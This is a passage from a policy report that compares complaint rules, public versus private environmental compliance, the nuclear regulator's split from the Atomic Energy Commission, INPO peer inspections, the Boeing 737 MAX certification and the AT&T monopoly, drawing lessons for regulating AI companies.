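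A company is safer from retaliation when someone else can complain on its behalf. Under the EU's State aid rules, a trade association can file the complaint, and officials may struggle to tell which of its 20 members asked for it. China goes further and accepts reports from anyone. The US GAO requires the protester to be a bidder, so the company has to identify itself to the agency it hopes to keep as a customer. This rule stops non-bidders from delaying contracts, but it puts companies that depend on the agency's business at greater risk of retaliation.

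China's spot checks protect these companies better still, because nobody has to complain. If a regulator picks documents at random, officials can't infer from an inspection that a particular company has accused them. An independent body could likewise check a random sample of large AI computing contracts and subsidies each year, but it would still need access to contracts that the government considered secret.

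Some agencies will retaliate against companies that complain, and a company will struggle to prove it because an agency can always find another reason not to renew a contract. Lawmakers could address this by adapting the American law that protects federal whistleblowers. Under that law, an employee has to show that a report contributed to a punishment, and the agency must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Companies could get similar protection for two years after a complaint. An agency could still drop a supplier for bad performance, but only if it had a record of the problems from before the dispute.

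Even this would not protect a company whose government can hurt it through an unrelated power. For example, the GAO can't hear a complaint about an export licence or a data centre permit. Under its complaint rules, Shanghai asks for the title, number or source of a written measure, so if officials told a company in a meeting to stop buying a certain chip, the company would have little to report.

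## What do other industries show about public, regulated and self-regulated firms?

Most AI rules and promises are too new to judge by their results. Power plants, nuclear reactors, airliners and telephones have much longer records, and they cover state-owned bodies, private firms overseen by a regulator, firms that inspect one another, and a regulated monopoly.

### Do public bodies follow rules better than private firms?

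American environmental records suggest that a state laboratory would not follow safety rules more willingly than a company would, even though it has no shareholders to please. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities that do similar work under the same federal laws.

The Clean Air Act analysis used government records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. The Safe Drinking Water Act analysis used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of these utilities. Both analyses estimated the effect of ownership while accounting for other differences, such as a facility's size, its past violations, local unemployment and the state it was in.

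| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean-air rules in a year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious breach of clean-air rules | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Breaches of drinking-water health limits | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on drinking water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any formal or informal sanction after a clean-air breach | About 1% less likely | No |
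| Fine after a clean-air breach | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water breach | 3% less likely | No |

The differences are real but modest. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke clean-air rules in a typical year, so a 9% increase is only about one percentage point. The evidence is weaker for punishment than for violations, because chance could easily explain two of the three results.

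Konisky and Teodoro think that public managers find it harder to pay for compliance. A private utility can usually pass the cost on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes. Public managers also have less to fear from regulators, who can't close a town's only waterworks and whose fines fall on the people the regulators are supposed to protect. Political allies can also shield a public agency from the law. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened a protected fish, Congress exempted the dam from the law.

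Unlike the plants in the Gujarat audit experiment, these facilities were not randomly assigned, so public ones may differ from private ones in ways the records don't capture. A public hospital might have older boilers. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility that reports under the Clean Air Act, public ones still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference to water systems' compliance, though Konisky and Teodoro argue that its results broadly agree with theirs after allowing for differences in method. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions.

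The study is good evidence against assuming that public ownership prevents violations, though it doesn't prove that public ownership causes them. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, and a state or federal agency could inspect them. A secret national AI laboratory would probably be harder to discipline. The government would also lose money by punishing it, as a state does when it punishes a company in which it owns shares.

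### When one agency promoted and policed nuclear power

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began in 1946 with a near-monopoly on nuclear technology. A 1954 law opened the field to private companies and gave the AEC three jobs: making weapons, promoting civilian nuclear power and protecting the public from its dangers. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that these jobs were "incompatible" within one agency.

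A 1956 case illustrates the conflict. A group of electricity companies wanted to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's expert advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure it could run there safely. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the group answer the safety questions before it started the reactor. They also refused to give Michigan's governor the advisers' report. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and part of the fuel melted, but the reactor did not release dangerous amounts of radiation.

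According to Walker and Wellock, promoting nuclear power seemed more urgent to AEC officials than safety, though they don't accuse the agency of ignoring safety. The officials expected scientists to answer the open safety questions in time, but were much less sure that companies would build reactors at all. They also feared that the Soviet Union would win what one commissioner called a "nuclear power race".

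After the 1956 case, congressional staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead made the advisers' reports public and required public hearings on reactor applications.

In 1971, after tests cast doubt on reactors' emergency cooling systems, the AEC rushed out temporary standards to avoid delaying licensing. Later hearings lasted 135 days and revealed that its own experts disagreed about those standards. The same year, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had made "a mockery" of a new environmental law by interpreting its duties too narrowly. The AEC accepted the ruling, but while the court could make it obey that law, it could not change the agency's basic mission.

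By 1974, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted one agency to promote it and another to regulate it, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, and the NRC began work on 19 January 1975. A separate agency took over energy research (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

The split removed an obvious conflict of interest, but it did not by itself make reactors safe. In 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Complaints about regulatory capture also continued. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) argued that the NRC lacked the resources or the commitment to regulate the industry properly.

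The US federal office that tests AI models has a similar conflict, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports of American AI. The nuclear record is a reason to separate testing from promotion early. But the old worry about recruitment is even more serious for AI, because companies can pay researchers far more than a regulator can.

### Why do nuclear companies inspect each other?

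In December 1979 the companies that ran American reactors created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied it as a possible model for oil companies. When the commission reported in 2011, INPO was sending about 20 inspectors to each of 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that inspection only. They spent two weeks at the plant and three or four more weeks preparing and writing up their findings.

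INPO grades each site from one (best) to five. Once a year its president gathered the companies' chief executives in a private room and revealed every grade. Any executive whose site had scored a four had to explain why on the spot. A five meant the site had to shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

INPO could afford good inspectors because its member companies gave it about $99 million in 2010, and it paid salaries comparable to the companies' own. It still took time to gain authority. Some members challenged it during its first five years, according to slides published by CSIS.

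The companies also had strong financial reasons to listen to INPO. Sites with good grades paid lower premiums to the industry's shared insurer, which would probably have stopped covering any company that left it. American law also makes all reactor owners contribute if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own liability insurance covers. The nuclear-power blogger Jack Devanney argues that this shared liability made INPO effective, and that the NRC deserves little credit.

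Shared liability gives companies a reason to check one another. Suppose six AI companies had to split the cost of any accident equally. A $60 billion accident would cost each company $10 billion, even if it had done nothing wrong. If inspections cut the yearly chance of such an accident by half a percentage point, they would be worth up to $50 million a year to each company.

But the regulator also mattered, as events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggest. From December 1984 INPO reported serious safety problems there, including employees sleeping on the job. It sent letters and more inspectors, but found the owner's response unsatisfactory. INPO's concerns led the NRC to order the plant to shut down in 1987. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure had not fixed the plant in more than two years,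 but it became much more powerful once the owner needed the NRC's permission to reopen.

The National Commission reports that emergency shutdowns became much rarer after INPO's creation, and that the rate of collective radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. INPO probably helped, but the NRC also changed its approach after Three Mile Island, and there was no similar group of American plants outside INPO for comparison. INPO and the NRC still work closely together and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety.

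Self-policing has a worse record when no regulator backs it. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed".

Copying INPO would be harder for AI companies than the White House accord's promise of regular meetings might suggest. In 1979, most electricity companies sold power in separate areas, so they lost little by showing one another how they operated. An Anthropic engineer who inspected OpenAI would see a direct competitor's secrets. The National Commission raised similar concerns about oil companies, which also worried that joint safety work might lead to antitrust claims.

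INPO also keeps its reports confidential, so the public can't check whether it is too lenient. David Lochbaum, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned that a company's workers may be biased in choosing what to examine, and that their self-assessments could not replace the NRC's engineering inspections. A similar body for AI would therefore be most useful alongside a regulator that could inspect companies itself and stop dangerous work.

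### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX?

Before an airline can fly a new model of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that the design meets its standards. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees, who stay on the company's payroll, approve parts of the design on its behalf. Since 2009 Boeing has managed its own unit of these employees under FAA supervision. When the 737 MAX came under investigation, the unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw it.

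The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. It was the twelfth version of an aircraft from the 1960s, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). To make it handle like the previous version, Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it before two crashes that killed 346 people, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019.

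The Democratic majority of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report in September 2020. The report blamed Boeing's engineers for wrong technical assumptions, Boeing's managers for a lack of transparency and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight", according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

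Much of the failure involved information that never reached the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, while federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four. No rule required Boeing to tell the FAA, and it didn't. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 an employee authorised to act for the FAA raised a concern inside Boeing but did not pass it on to the FAA. Boeing also made MCAS about four times as powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know.

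Boeing had good commercial reasons to avoid a disaster. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) puts the company's losses in the billions of dollars. But such losses were a future risk, while Boeing was already losing customers to a new Airbus model.

Some inquiries condemned the system of delegation, but a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary defended it in January 2020 and concluded that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer. The wider safety record supports the view that delegation can work. From February 2009 to January 2025, no crash of a large US airliner killed more than one person. But the MAX shows that delegation is dangerous when the regulator doesn't understand the parts of a design it has handed over.

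In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more information about critical systems, gave the FAA more say over which company employees act on its behalf and made it illegal to pressure those employees. These changes would suit AI too. If a company's own staff test its models, the law could require them to report any sign of a dangerous capability directly to the regulator, not just to the company's board, as under the White House accord.

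Other countries' regulators also provided a check on the FAA. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, the EU followed a day later, and the FAA a day after that. An AI company that sells worldwide could likewise face a second regulator if its own government were too lenient.

### What did the telephone monopoly deliver and block?

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T provided most American telephone service. Its Bell System combined local telephone companies, a long-distance network, an equipment maker and a research laboratory. AT&T was a private company, but federal and state regulators controlled its prices, much as utility regulators do for electricity. A merger of all the frontier AI developers could lead to a similar arrangement.

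The Bell System helped raise the share of American homes with a telephone from about 35% in 1920 to about 90% in 1970, although rising incomes explain part of this increase. It kept local service cheap partly by charging high prices for long-distance calls. Its secure income also paid for long-term research at Bell Labs, where scientists invented the transistor in 1947.

A 1956 antitrust settlement made AT&T license its existing patents free of charge. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) that the free licensing led to more innovation in other industries but not in telephone equipment, where AT&T's Bell System could still keep competitors out.

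AT&T often kept competitors out by citing the network's safety. It banned customers from attaching other companies' devices, including the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't hear the conversation. The maker complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1948, and the FCC sided with AT&T in 1955. An appeals court overturned that decision in 1956.

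In 1968 the FCC struck down AT&T's general ban on connecting outside equipment to its network, in a case about the Carterfone, a device that linked telephones to two-way radios. AT&T then made customers rent a protective box before they could connect rival equipment. The FCC eventually replaced this requirement with published technical standards, and any company whose equipment met them could sell it. The standards protected the network without letting AT&T decide who could compete. Published tests for AI models could likewise guard against danger without letting established companies decide who can compete, if officials can define the danger precisely enough.

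The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, and the company agreed to a break-up that took effect on 1 January 1984. Seven regional companies took over local service, while AT&T kept long-distance calls, manufacturing and Bell Labs. The regional companies had to give AT&T's competitors equal access to their networks. AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90% in 1984 to less than half by the late 1990s.

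Long-distance prices also fell sharply, though partly because the FCC moved some network costs from call charges to monthly bills. In a later study, Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that telecommunications patenting rose after the break-up, mainly because companies outside the old Bell System patented more. But Bell Labs lost its protected source of funding and gradually did less basic research. The industry also became concentrated again, and in 2005 SBC, one of the regional companies, bought AT&T and took its name.

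The telephone case is better evidence about cloud computing than about AI models. A new long-distance company could not reach customers without AT&T's local wires, and many AI developers depend on a few cloud companies in the same way. But customers can already switch between several frontier models, so the telephone case gives less reason to break up a model developer that owns no cloud. The AT&T break-up also came ten years after the lawsuit began, which would be a very long time in AI.

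### Where AI differs

AI changes much faster than these industries did. INPO inspected each site every two years, and the FAA took about five years to certify the MAX. An AI company may release several models in that time, so a duty to report bad results promptly would stay useful longer than any specific test.

Pollution is also much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, as the comparison with Gujarat's audits showed. Belfield notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even releasing it. A regulator might therefore record no violations because nobody had found the right test. Until measurement improves, comparing violations at public and private AI laboratories would reveal little about which were safer.

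Foreign rivals put more pressure on AI companies than on water utilities or local telephone companies. The AEC and Boeing also faced foreign competition, and both cases suggest that it encourages haste. But Airbus needed American approval before US airlines could fly its aircraft, whereas people can download a foreign AI model without asking any regulator. Governments should still find it easier to monitor who can train the largest models than to monitor nuclear equipment. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of internationally controlled nuclear equipment.

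Some harm from AI may be impossible to reverse, and this is its most worrying difference from other industries. The nuclear industry created INPO after Three Mile Island, and Congress tightened aircraft certification after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The crashes were terrible, but regulators could ground every MAX within days and keep it grounded until Boeing had fixed the design. If thieves copied a dangerous model's weights and shared them online, no government could be sure of recovering every copy. Regulators therefore have a stronger reason to require security and testing before the first serious accident, even though they will have less evidence about which precautions work.
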